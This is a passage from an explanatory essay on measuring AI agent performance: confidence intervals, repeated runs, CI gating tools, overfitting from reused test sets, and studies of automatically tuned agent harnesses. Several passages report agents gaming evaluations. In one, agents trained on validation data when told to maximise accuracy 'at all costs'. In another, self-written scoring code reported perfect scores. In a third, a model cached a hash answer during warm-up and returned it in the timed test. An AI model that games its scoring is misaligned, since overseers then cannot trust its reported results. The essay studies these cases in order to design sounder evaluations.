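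Repeated runs help more when comparing two versions. Pairing the results by task already cancels much of the variation between tasks, and Wang found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models must be 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing and 8 points with it. With pairing and many runs per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent on all 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Their calculation covers only variation between runs, so the conclusion would apply to those 500 tasks and might not hold for others.

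*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a statistically significant difference between one run of each method can't establish that the methods differ. This seems too strong if the attempts are independent, because the variation a paired test measures already includes the luck of each attempt. The warning does apply when something affects a whole session, such as a provider updating the model halfway through.

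### Success once, on average or every time

With several runs per task, a team can report not only pass@1 but also pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of $k$ attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all $k$. If each attempt independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, the agent has a $1-0.2^5=99.97$ per cent chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a $0.8^5=33$ per cent chance of solving it all five times.

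Attempts on the same task are rarely independent, because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are too hard. If it always solved 80 per cent of the tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 80 per cent. Real agents fall between that case and full independence. The figures in brackets below are calculated from pass@1 as if attempts were independent.

| Agent | pass@1 | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
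|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% (88%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% (99.4%) | 49.1% (10%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks | 87.2% | 88% (99.997%) | 84% (50%) |

Retries therefore help less, and results are more consistent, than they would be if attempts were independent. Consistency can still be poor on hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once in three attempts, but solved only one of them all three times.

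The right figure to use depends on the consequences of a failure. A coding agent can try five times if reliable tests can identify a successful attempt, so pass@5 is relevant. The refund agent can't take back a payment to the wrong person, so for tasks like that the shop should look at how often all $k$ attempts succeed.

### AgentAssay: pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) describes a tool that builds such statistics into CI. The paper opens with an agent that routes 93 per cent of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71 per cent by Wednesday, after a provider silently updates the model. Bhardwaj calls the scenario "not hypothetical" but offers no data for it, so the figures are only an illustration.

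The tool runs the agent many times on one scenario and computes a Wilson interval for its pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85 per cent and the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, the verdict is "inconclusive" after 100 runs and "pass" after 200. The CI gate blocks a failing version and sends an inconclusive one to a person.

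When the tool compares two versions, it gives a pass only if it finds no significant drop and the test had enough power to find one. This improves on ordinary CI, which passes a change when no drop is visible, however small the suite is. The rule for reporting a regression is weaker, because it requires the measured drop to be both significant and at least as large as a minimum $\delta$ set by the team. If the true drop is exactly $\delta$, the measured drop will be smaller than that about half the time, so the tool can report only about half of such regressions, whereas the paper's theorem gives 90 per cent at the usual settings. A team can avoid this problem by setting the minimum well below the smallest drop it wants to catch.

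To save runs, AgentAssay can use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose it is testing whether an agent still succeeds 90 per cent of the time or has fallen to 80. A success is $0.9/0.8=1.125$ times as likely at 90 per cent as at 80, and a failure is half as likely. The tool multiplies these ratios as results arrive. At the paper's usual error rates, it stops when the product favours 90 per cent by 9.5 to 1 or 80 per cent by 18 to 1, so an agent that never fails passes after 20 runs.

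Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs with five models in three domains (e-commerce, customer support and coding) and cost $227. The sequential test needed 22 runs per check, 78 per cent fewer than the 100 in the fixed design. But every run in this comparison passed, and Bhardwaj had not planted any regressions. The comparison therefore shows the reduction only for agents that never fail, and it does not measure how often the tool catches a worse agent. Bhardwaj says that experiments with planted regressions are in preparation.

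Two bolder claims have the same problem. AgentAssay also summarises each run as a "behavioural fingerprint", a list of numbers for things like tool use, length and cost, and reports that fingerprints detected changes 86 per cent of the time where pass/fail tests detected none. There was no known regression to find, so these detections could just as well be false alarms. The headline saving of 100 per cent comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones, but Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs of that version.

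Bhardwaj's recommended CI setting also seems to allow too few runs. It caps each scenario at 30 runs and is meant to catch drops of 15 percentage points or more. To detect a fall from 90 to 75 per cent with 90 per cent power, the paper's own fixed-sample formula requires 106 runs per version. Stopping early would lower the average number of runs, but probably not to 30 or fewer.

### Where the tasks come from

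All these formulas assume that the tasks are a random sample from the distribution of interest. Miller states this assumption by treating an evaluation's questions as drawn from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

Tasks often come in related groups, and Miller gives a way to correct the standard error for this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. If the shop's 50 tasks were five minor variations on each of ten conversations, and the variations on each conversation passed or failed together, the shop would have only ten independent tasks. At an 80 per cent pass rate, the standard error would then be 12.6 points, compared with 5.7 from the simple formula.

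No such correction exists for hand-picked tasks, like the shop's regression tasks. If the agent passes 50 of them, the 5.8 per cent bound doesn't apply to what the shop's customers request, because nobody drew the tasks from those requests. But Wang notes that a team that cares only about a specific set of questions needs to consider only the variation between runs, so with enough repeated runs the shop can at least show that the new version still handles those 50 tasks.

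None of the suite's tasks involves a gift. If one in twenty customer refund requests concerns a gift, and the brief agent now mishandles all the gift requests it used to get right, its success rate with customers could fall by as much as five percentage points. The suite score would not reflect this drop, however many times the shop reran the suite.

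## What happens when the same tasks are used to judge every change?

After the one-sentence change, the refund agent's developer will propose dozens more over the following months, and CI will test all of them on the same 50 tasks. The standard errors above hold only for a version picked without looking at its results on those tasks, so they will no longer apply once she starts picking versions by those results.

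Suppose she writes 20 versions of the prompt, all with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and keeps the one with the best score. If the versions' results were independent, the winner would pass about 45 of the 50 tasks on average, or 90 per cent. In practice the versions would tend to fail the same hard tasks, so their scores would differ less by luck. If half the variance lies between tasks, as in Wang's curve, the winner beats the average version by about 7 points, but new customers will see none of that gain.

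This would happen even if she had written all 20 versions before running any of them. Adaptive overfitting goes further because she uses each result to write the next version. Suppose the agent fails a task about a broken kettle. The developer reads the conversation, adds a rule about kettles and runs CI again. The agent now passes the task, so she keeps the rule and turns to the next failure. If each rule helps with one task and nothing else, ten rules can raise the score from 80 to 100 per cent while the success rate on new tasks stays at 80 per cent.

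She could do much the same without reading any of the tasks. In an extreme case, the agent must approve or refuse a refund in every task, and it does so by looking up the order number in a list of 50 answers that she filled in by tossing a coin. She reverses one answer at a time and keeps the reversal if the CI score rises. After 50 tries, every answer on the list is correct, but the list doesn't help the agent with any other order. Each try showed her only whether the score had improved, which is one bit of information, and 50 bits are exactly enough to record the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. If there had been 20,000 tasks, the same 50 bits would have given her only 50 of the answers. The danger therefore depends on how much information about the tasks can reach the next version, relative to the number of tasks.

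### ease.ml/ci: a test set with a limited life

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a CI system for classifiers built around this idea. The same statistics apply to agents, because an agent passes or fails each task just as a classifier gets each item right or wrong.

The team writes its test condition using three quantities: the accuracy $n$ of the new model, the accuracy $o$ of the old one, and the share $d$ of items on which their predictions differ. The condition

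$$n-o>0.02\pm0.01$$

requires the new model to be two points better, with a measurement error of at most one point. Adding $d<0.1\pm0.01$ also limits the new model to changing a tenth of the old predictions. Many of the system's users wanted both together, so that quality improves without a sudden change in behaviour.

Like AgentAssay, the system checks the condition against a whole confidence interval, so the result can be true, false or unknown. The team chooses in advance between a mode that counts "unknown" as a fail, to guard against false positives, and one that counts it as a pass, to guard against false negatives.

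The team also chooses a reliability, such as 99.99 per cent, and the number of changes the test set must last for, such as 32. A system that guards against false positives then has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting through all 32 changes without passing one that breaks the condition.

How many tasks this takes depends on what the developer finds out, and there are three feedback modes:

- With full feedback, she sees at once whether each change passed.
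- With no feedback, the system accepts every change and emails the real verdict to somebody else, so her next version can't depend on it.
- In the hybrid mode, she sees each verdict, but the first pass retires the test set.

The hybrid mode needs no more tasks than the mode without feedback, because as long as she is still using the set, every verdict has been "fail", and she can react to only one possible sequence of verdicts. But the set may be usable for only two or three changes.

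When a set reaches its limit, the system requests a new one and gives developers the old one as a validation set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), a later overview from the same group, classifies both this kind of overfitting and out-of-date data as problems of timeliness.

Renggli, Karlaš and their co-authors tried the system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. They used 5,509 test items that the organisers published afterwards. The developer wanted the system to accept her last model, but under all three conditions they tried, it kept the second-last one, which agreed with the models' accuracy on the test items.

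### How many tasks would 50 changes need?

Suppose the shop plans 50 changes and wants every score to be within 3 points of the true success rate, with 95 per cent confidence for all 50 together. For a version fixed before anyone looks at its results, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on $n$ random tasks misses the true rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $N$ such versions, the probability that at least one score misses is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this equal to the permitted risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

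$$n\geq\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the denominator is 0.0018.

| How the 50 versions come about | Calculation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | $\ln(2\times50/0.05)/0.0018$ | about 4,200 |
| Each depends on earlier pass/fail answers | $\ln(2\times2^{50}/0.05)/0.0018$ | about 21,300 |
| A fresh set of tasks for every change | $50\times4{,}223$ | about 211,000 |

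The versions in the second row depend on the tasks, which the formula doesn't allow. But if the developer reacts only to pass or fail, we could in principle list in advance every version she might submit. There is one first version, two possible second versions (one if the first passes, another if it fails), four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of $2^{50}-1$. We could write this list without seeing any of the tasks, so the formula applies to it, and it includes whichever 50 versions she actually submits. Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, even a list this long only increases the number of tasks needed about fivefold.

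*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) gives the formulas behind the first and third rows. Its formula for dependent versions counts one more round of answers and gives about 21,700. The ease.ml/ci formulas limit the error in only one direction, which removes the factor of 2 inside the logarithm and gives about 3,800, 20,900 and 192,000. These small differences don't affect the comparison.

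The comparison favours reuse if making the tasks takes most of the effort, as it did for ease.ml/ci. The ease.ml/ci paper describes 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 changes as reasonable, because two to four engineers could label that many items in a day at two seconds each. An agent task needs an environment and a grader. If each task took an hour to build, 21,300 tasks would take one person about twelve years of full-time work.

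Reusing one set takes fewer tasks but more runs, which also cost money. Testing 50 versions on the same 21,300 tasks takes more than a million runs, while testing each version on a fresh set takes 211,000 in total. At Bhardwaj's cost of about three cents per run, the reused set would cost roughly $32,000 to run and the fresh sets $6,300. A shop that could generate tasks cheaply from its customer records might do better with fresh ones.

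The figure of 21,300 tasks also holds only if the developer sees nothing except pass or fail. The same counting method requires about 47,000 tasks if she sees one of five grades, and about 357,000 if she sees the exact score, which is more than fresh sets would need. If she reads the failed conversations, as most developers do, the method gives no useful limit, because she could learn almost anything about the tasks from a conversation.

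Again, comparing two versions takes more data than measuring one. For 32 changes with full feedback, 99 per cent reliability and a tolerance of 5 points, Renggli and colleagues calculate that a condition on $n$ alone takes 5,358 items and a condition on $n-o$ takes 21,984. The comparison needs far fewer items when the two models rarely disagree. At a tolerance of one point and 99.99 per cent reliability, their basic method needs about 642,000 items to compare two models, but 67,000 are enough if the models disagree on at most 10 per cent of them. People only have to label the items on which the models disagree, which is 2,188 labels per change.

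ease.ml/meter is designed for a developer who does read her failures. She gets full access to a validation set, while a second set of tasks stays hidden. After each change, the system compares the two scores and shows her which of, say, five bands the difference falls into. In the terms used earlier, this splits the generalisation gap $L-F$ into two parts: the validation score minus the hidden score, which the system can measure, and the hidden score minus $F$, which it limits with the formula above. If the first part grows too large, she needs new validation tasks.

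A variant of the meter shows only the worst band so far. Because this reading can never go down, there are far fewer possible histories to cover. For ten changes, a tolerance of one point and 99 per cent confidence, Hubis and colleagues calculate that fresh sets would take 380,000 items, the ordinary meter 108,000 and this variant 66,000. The developer learns less about each version, though, because when the reading doesn't change she knows only that the latest version is no worse than the worst one so far.

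### Benchmarks that survived reuse

The count of $2^{50}$ allows for a developer who exploits every answer as cleverly as possible, like the one with the list of coin tosses. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) traces the theory behind this count to Dwork and co-authors, who showed in 2015 that conclusions from reused data remain valid if the analyst receives only a limited amount of information about the data. In the same year, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard changes only when a new model beats the best one so far, and then shows a rounded score. Competitors learn less from this than from an exact score for every entry, so they are less able to overfit.

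Machine learning researchers had ignored such precautions for years with surprisingly little harm. In 2019, Recht and co-authors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had repeatedly used to compare classifiers. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If adaptive overfitting had caused most of the fall, some of the apparent improvements should have vanished.

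Roelofs and co-authors found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle. Competitors on this website see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a private leaderboard based on separate data decides the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that sets Kaggle competitions for AI agents, reports that entries sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, and it scores its agents against the private one. These findings are compatible, because overfitting can be rare across a hundred competitions and still distort the results of one.

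For the shop, these findings are more reassuring about using CI to check whether the new version is better than the old one than about using its scores to predict how many customers will be served, which is what the manager wants to know. The image benchmarks still ranked models well after years of reuse, but the scores on the old images were too high for that kind of prediction.

The benchmarks were also much larger than an agent suite. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images. The error bound in the formula above shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so, all else equal, it is about 32 times as wide for 50 tasks as for 50,000 images.

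Researchers have offered several explanations for the benchmarks' durability. Mania and co-authors point out that competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand models may amount to far fewer distinct ones. Feldman and co-authors show that a test is harder to exploit when each item has many possible answers. This helps with ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but wouldn't help with a test where the only answers are to approve or refuse a refund. Arora and Zhang suggest that winning methods are easy to describe. A method that can be described in a sentence can contain very little information about the test set, no matter how many scores the researcher saw while developing it.

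### Strategies that fit into a few words

The last explanation is hard to test on humans because they can't forget what they have seen. Bertran and colleagues instead used AI agents, which can start again with an empty context. One agent, the explorer, tries to build the best machine-learning model it can and checks each attempt on a validation set. A second agent reads the explorer's records and compresses the strategy into a very short prompt. A third, the reproducer, gets this prompt and the training data, but no validation data, code or records, and builds its own model. All three agents were instances of Claude Opus running in Claude Code.

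If the reproducer's model is as good as the explorer's, whatever the explorer learned from the validation set fitted into the prompt. In one example, the explorer trained a small language model with about 30 settings changed from their defaults. The reproducers matched it with a prompt of only 16 tokens, which listed settings such as the number of layers, the optimiser and the batch size. With 8 tokens, the results were much worse.

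The full experiment covered eight datasets: census records, gene expression, the sentiment of film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. The explorer made up to several hundred attempts on each. Whenever it reached a new best validation score (a checkpoint), the researchers had its strategy compressed into a prompt and reproduced from it. With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5 per cent of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures involved image classification, where the short prompt left out details that mattered. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

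The explorer also showed no visible overfitting after hundreds of attempts. On all eight datasets, its validation scores stayed close to its scores on held-out data.

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues hid the score from the explorer and gave it only one bit, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well as before on held-out data, or slightly better. It seems that the changes that mattered were large enough for one bit to reveal them, and that the exact score added little.

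This feedback also gives a tighter guarantee than the $2^{50}$ count. The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and at most 7 improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the $j$-th improvement consists only of the positions of the other $j-1$ among the remaining 49 attempts. There are $\binom{49}{j-1}$ such histories, and with the 5 per cent risk shared equally among the seven improvements, the bound becomes

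$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2\binom{49}{j-1}\big/\tfrac{0.05}{7}\right)}{2n}}.$$

For 5,000 validation items, this gives an error bound of 2.4 points at the first improvement, when there is only one possible history, and 4.7 points at the seventh, when there are about 14 million. If the shop accepted the same limits, it would need about 12,300 tasks to keep the error within 3 points, compared with 21,300 for 50 unrestricted pass/fail answers. The guarantee covers only the versions that set a new best, but those are the ones the shop would keep.

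A tighter version of the bound, which works for accuracy scores far from 50 per cent, gave widths of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. Validation and held-out scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The short-prompt experiment comes with a much weaker guarantee because there are an enormous number of possible 32-token prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the corresponding bound is about 20 points wide, and it applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose, since a sensible strategy uses a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The bound adds little to the evidence from the successful reproductions.

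The researchers then deliberately induced overfitting to test whether the method would detect it. They gave the explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels that an agent could match only by memorising them. The explorers trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result.

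These gains disappeared when a reproducer started again from a 128-token prompt. Treating a failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting correctly flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. But training on the test data is one of the crudest forms of overfitting. A developer who slowly adjusts a prompt to 50 familiar tasks would leave a much smaller gap, and the experiment doesn't show that this method would detect it.

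Contamination is another possibility. If Claude was trained on some of these public datasets, it could have information about the validation set that never passed through the prompt or the one-bit signal. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. They acknowledge that only tests on datasets newer than the model could settle the question.

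### Overfitting or unreliable scores?

Other experiments with research agents had seemed to show serious overfitting. In MLE-bench, an agent typically tries many solutions, scores each on validation data and submits the one with the best score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the experimenters instead picked the solution that did best on the hidden test data. This raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The earlier work also found that test performance got worse when the agents searched for longer.

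Those 9 to 13 points are the gap in test score between the solution with the best validation score and the solution with the best test score. Some of that gap would exist without any overfitting, because the best test score is partly due to luck on the test data, just as the refund agent's score was partly due to luck when its developer picked the best of 20 equal prompts.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the decline over time came instead from unreliable scores. In the earlier systems, agents measured their own solutions, often on a new random split of the data each time. A mediocre solution could get the top score through a lucky split, and later solutions could then be built on it. Bugs did even more damage, because some solutions had evaluation code that reported a perfect score on any data, and no correctly scored solution could overtake them.

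The AIRA2 system splits the labelled data once, at random, and keeps the same split for every run. The agents train on 80 per cent. A separate program, rather than the agents themselves, scores each solution on another 10 per cent, and the agents see the score but never the labels. The system uses the last 10 per cent only after the search, to choose which solution to submit.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, running each three times. The figures below show the average percentile the agent would have reached on the human leaderboard.

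| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, hidden labels | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4. Either way, they are large compared with the standard errors of about 4 points for each figure. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is much too small to confirm the decline that earlier work reported, so these results are better evidence that self-scoring stops progress than that it reverses progress.

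We can't tell from this comparison which part of the new procedure helped, because the split, the hidden labels, the separate scoring and the final selection all changed together. In a more useful comparison, the researchers also chose the final solution using the 10 per cent that had guided the whole search. If the agents had overfitted to that data, this choice should have been clearly worse than one based on untouched data, and it should have got worse as the search went on. The two choices performed almost equally well, and test results kept improving under both.

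That is good evidence that reusing the same data was not the main problem over 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still appear when agents get more computing time. The distinction matters for the shop because unreliable scores require a fixed grader that the agent can't touch and more runs per task, while adaptive overfitting requires new tasks.

In both sets of experiments, the agents were selecting machine-learning models, while the shop is selecting an agent policy. The theorem covers both kinds of selection because its proof requires only a score between 0 and 1 on randomly drawn items and a limit on what the developer learns about those items.

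The experimental results may not carry over to prompt editing. The research agents had a separate training set, usually with tens of thousands of examples or more, so they could find general improvements there and use the validation set only to confirm them. Someone who edits a prompt often has only the suite's failures to learn from. A prompt can also name a particular product or order, and although one added sentence is a short description, the prompt becomes a long one if it gains an exception for every failed task.

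The validation sets were much larger too, with 5,000 items or more in the ordinary experiments. With the shop's 50 tasks, the 4.7-point bound at the seventh improvement becomes 47 points.

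## Do prompts and agent software tuned on one set of tasks work better on new ones?

The refund agent's developer reads a failed conversation, changes a sentence in the prompt and runs the suite again. In harness evolution, a program automates this process by asking a second language model to make the edits. Researchers can then directly test whether the tuning helps on new tasks by freezing the final harness and running it on tasks that the program never used.

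Most such programs follow a loop that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, set out as an algorithm. The program starts with a harness $h_1$ and $n$ tasks. In each round $k$:

1. The agent attempts every task with harness $h_k$, and a grader scores each attempt.
2. A model reads the traces and scores and summarises what failed and why.
3. Another model, the meta agent, reads the summaries of all rounds so far and writes the next harness, $h_{k+1}$.

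After $K$ rounds, the program keeps the version with the highest average score:

$$\hat h=\underset{h_k,\;k\le K}{\arg\max}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{i,k},$$

where $R_{i,k}$ is the score on task $i$ with harness $h_k$. This rule can favour a lucky version. The meta agent also learns far more about each failure than pass or fail, so the counting argument from the previous section sets no useful limit on overfitting. Only new tasks can show whether $\hat h$ is really better.

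### No average gain on 34 new tasks

Wang and colleagues ran this test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. The meta agent learned from 45 tasks, another 10 were used to choose which of five versions to keep, and the last 34 served as the test. The starting harness had one tool, which ran commands. The researchers switched off a component that looks up harnesses already tuned for the benchmark, so any gain had to come from the search. They averaged all results over two runs.

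| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

The paper concludes that current methods seem prone to "severe overfitting", especially with weaker models. I don't think the data support this. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so one attempt is worth about 1.5 percentage points. The two nonzero changes, including the one behind the remark about weaker models, each amount to roughly one attempt.

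Overfitting also requires a gain on the search tasks that doesn't carry over to new ones, and there was hardly any gain on the search tasks. In a separate experiment, the program searched on all 89 tasks and the researchers scored it on the same 89. Average pass@1 rose from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent, a gain of 2.1 points that could be due to luck in picking the best of five versions.

The best evidence for overfitting is in an appendix, where the researchers doubled the budget to ten rounds for Opus 4.6. Its pass@1 rose from 68.5 to 73.6 per cent on the search tasks, while it went from 63.3 to 63.0 per cent in the experiment with separate test tasks. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the second comparison again uses only 34 tasks.

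If half the variance in results on those 34 tasks is between runs, as in the earlier examples, the standard error is about 6 points for each model's change and about 3.4 points for the average change over three models. The evolved harnesses could therefore be 6 points better or worse on new tasks, and this experiment would probably not have shown it.

Wang and colleagues also read the edits and report that most of them "memorize fixes". But their examples, such as writing the verified properties of one dataset into the prompt, come from a variant that rewrites the harness for a single task, where memorising is a good strategy. When the program searched across many tasks, its first edits were usually general rules, such as producing the required files early, copying fragile data before changing it, and rechecking the constraints before finishing. These rules are sound advice for any terminal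 task, but they may have achieved so little because a capable model mostly follows them already.

### Five attempts or five harnesses?

A harness search makes many attempts at each task, so some of its apparent success could come from repeated tries. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave simpler methods the same five attempts per task on the full benchmark. The figures below are averages over the three models.

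| Use of the budget | No tests available | Tests identify a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |

In the first column, the model picks its favourite of the five independent attempts, and the other two methods submit their final attempt. In the second, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes. The paper also compares the 82.0 per cent for independent attempts with a pass@1 of 69.7 per cent for harness evolution, which is unfair because only the first figure uses the tests to pick out a successful attempt. In a fair comparison, the gap is 3 points, and harness evolution still does worst.

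Without tests, the search could also lower performance. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent when the meta agent had only its own assessment of which attempts had succeeded.

This is a good reason to distrust any study that reports a harness gain without a repeated-sampling baseline. Still, a harness that improved single attempts by even two points on new requests would be worth having for the shop. Repeated sampling costs five times as much on every future task, whereas a harness search is paid for once. Retries also don't suit the refund agent, because it can't take back a payment.

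### Adapting to one game

The same paper reports a strongly positive result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, and an agent that takes twice as many as a human on a level gets a quarter of the credit. Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games and a budget of 2,000 actions. They started from VISTA, a strong existing harness that shows the model the game as images.

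| What the agent may change while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its written notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and called them 132 times. The tools included ones for comparing two frames and tracking which states connect. The agent has to write each tool only once and can then use it for the rest of the game.

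The agent rewrites the harness during the game it is playing, and nobody tested a harness from one game on another, so this is adaptation to a task rather than transfer. Some transfer happens within a game, since the levels get harder and a tool written on an early level must still work on later ones. But the comparison shows only that a model can write useful harness code when it gets detailed feedback on the problem it is working on. It does not test the shop's plan, which is to write one prompt and use it for every customer.

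### From three tasks to their neighbours

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured how the gain from tuning changes as new tasks become less like the ones used for tuning. Their benchmark has 36 long engineering tasks in four families, each task scored from 0 to 1. They had Claude Opus 4.8 tune a harness for another model, LongCat-2.0, on three randomly chosen tasks from the System Optimization family, and froze the harness after four rounds.

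| Where they ran the frozen harness | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tuning tasks | +0.12 |
| The rest of the family, same model | +0.06 |
| The same family, with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated families | no clear gain |

Tuning raised the local score $L$ by 0.12 and the expected score on fresh tasks $F$ by about 0.06, so about half of the improvement carried over to fresh tasks and the rest widened the generalisation gap. Li and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary, and the smaller gains are uncertain because the family has only 12 other tasks. Still, I would expect a search that used three tasks to produce a gain that halves on neighbouring tasks and disappears on distant ones.

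Under the final harness's rules, the agent had to find out what the checker rewards, try a larger change when the score stalled, and restore its best verified version before finishing. All three rules depend on something scoring the work while the agent is doing it. They would be of little use to a refund agent, which learns that it made a mistake only when a customer complains.

In another experiment, each of seven models wrote a short file of lessons from a task it had already attempted, then received that file when attempting other tasks in the same family. This simple form of prompt tuning had mixed results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote lessons about checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and its average score rose by 0.093. None of its attempts scored zero with the lessons, compared with 13 of 57 without them. Claude Opus 4.7, however, spent six rounds applying a caching trick from its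 old task to inputs that rarely repeated, so caching only added work.

Gemini-3.1-Pro's average fell by 0.017, but its best score on one task, computing a cryptographic hash faster, rose by 0.620. Following its own lesson about "semantic mocking", the agent stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. A held-out test based only on scores would have counted this reuse of the trick on a new task as successful transfer.

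### Transfer in very small steps

*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on quite different kinds of task. Its system uses a record of past attempts to adjust the harness to each new task, without seeing the answer. After a search on most of Terminal-Bench, success on 18 held-out tasks rose from 72.2 to 80.6 per cent, a difference of one and a half tasks.

They also ran the search on two other benchmarks, one of financial analysis and one of programming, and tested the three resulting harnesses on six unrelated suites. Scores improved in 8 of these 18 comparisons, didn't change in 9 and fell slightly in 1. The untuned harness already had a perfect score on one suite, which accounts for three of the unchanged results.

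Each improvement probably amounts to only one or two tasks, because the scores are consistent with very small test suites. The largest gain, on a test of general knowledge, was from 0.818 to 0.879, which fits 27 and 29 successes out of 33. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, one harness rose from 0.706 to 0.765, which fits 12 and 13 out of 17. On a suite of harmful requests that the agent should refuse, all three harnesses rose from 0.879 to 0.909, which fits 29 and 30 out of 33. Huang and colleagues call the transfer "selective" and acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals.

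The results with other models are more convincing. The harness was developed with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of all six other models it was run with, by 10 points on average. So its benefit isn't limited to one model, though this result doesn't show whether it extends to new kinds of task.

### Faults that occur everywhere

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, separated tasks more carefully. The search used 60 tasks per round, 12 from each of five benchmarks, and never used a task twice. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness, starting from 49 lines of code. After five rounds, Xu tested the harness on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, and tested one model's harness on five other benchmarks.

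| Model | Change on held-out tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

On the five unseen benchmarks, the GPT-5.6 Sol harness scored an average of 12.5 points higher than the original, with an interval from 8.6 to 16.3. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents and the score rose from 34 to 90. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, and the interval includes zero.

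The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, 65 tasks ended with an error because a broad text search can print tens of millions of characters, more than the model accepts. Overlong outputs had already occurred on the tasks used in the harness search, which had added code to shorten them. With this code, the agent solved 57 of the 65 tasks.

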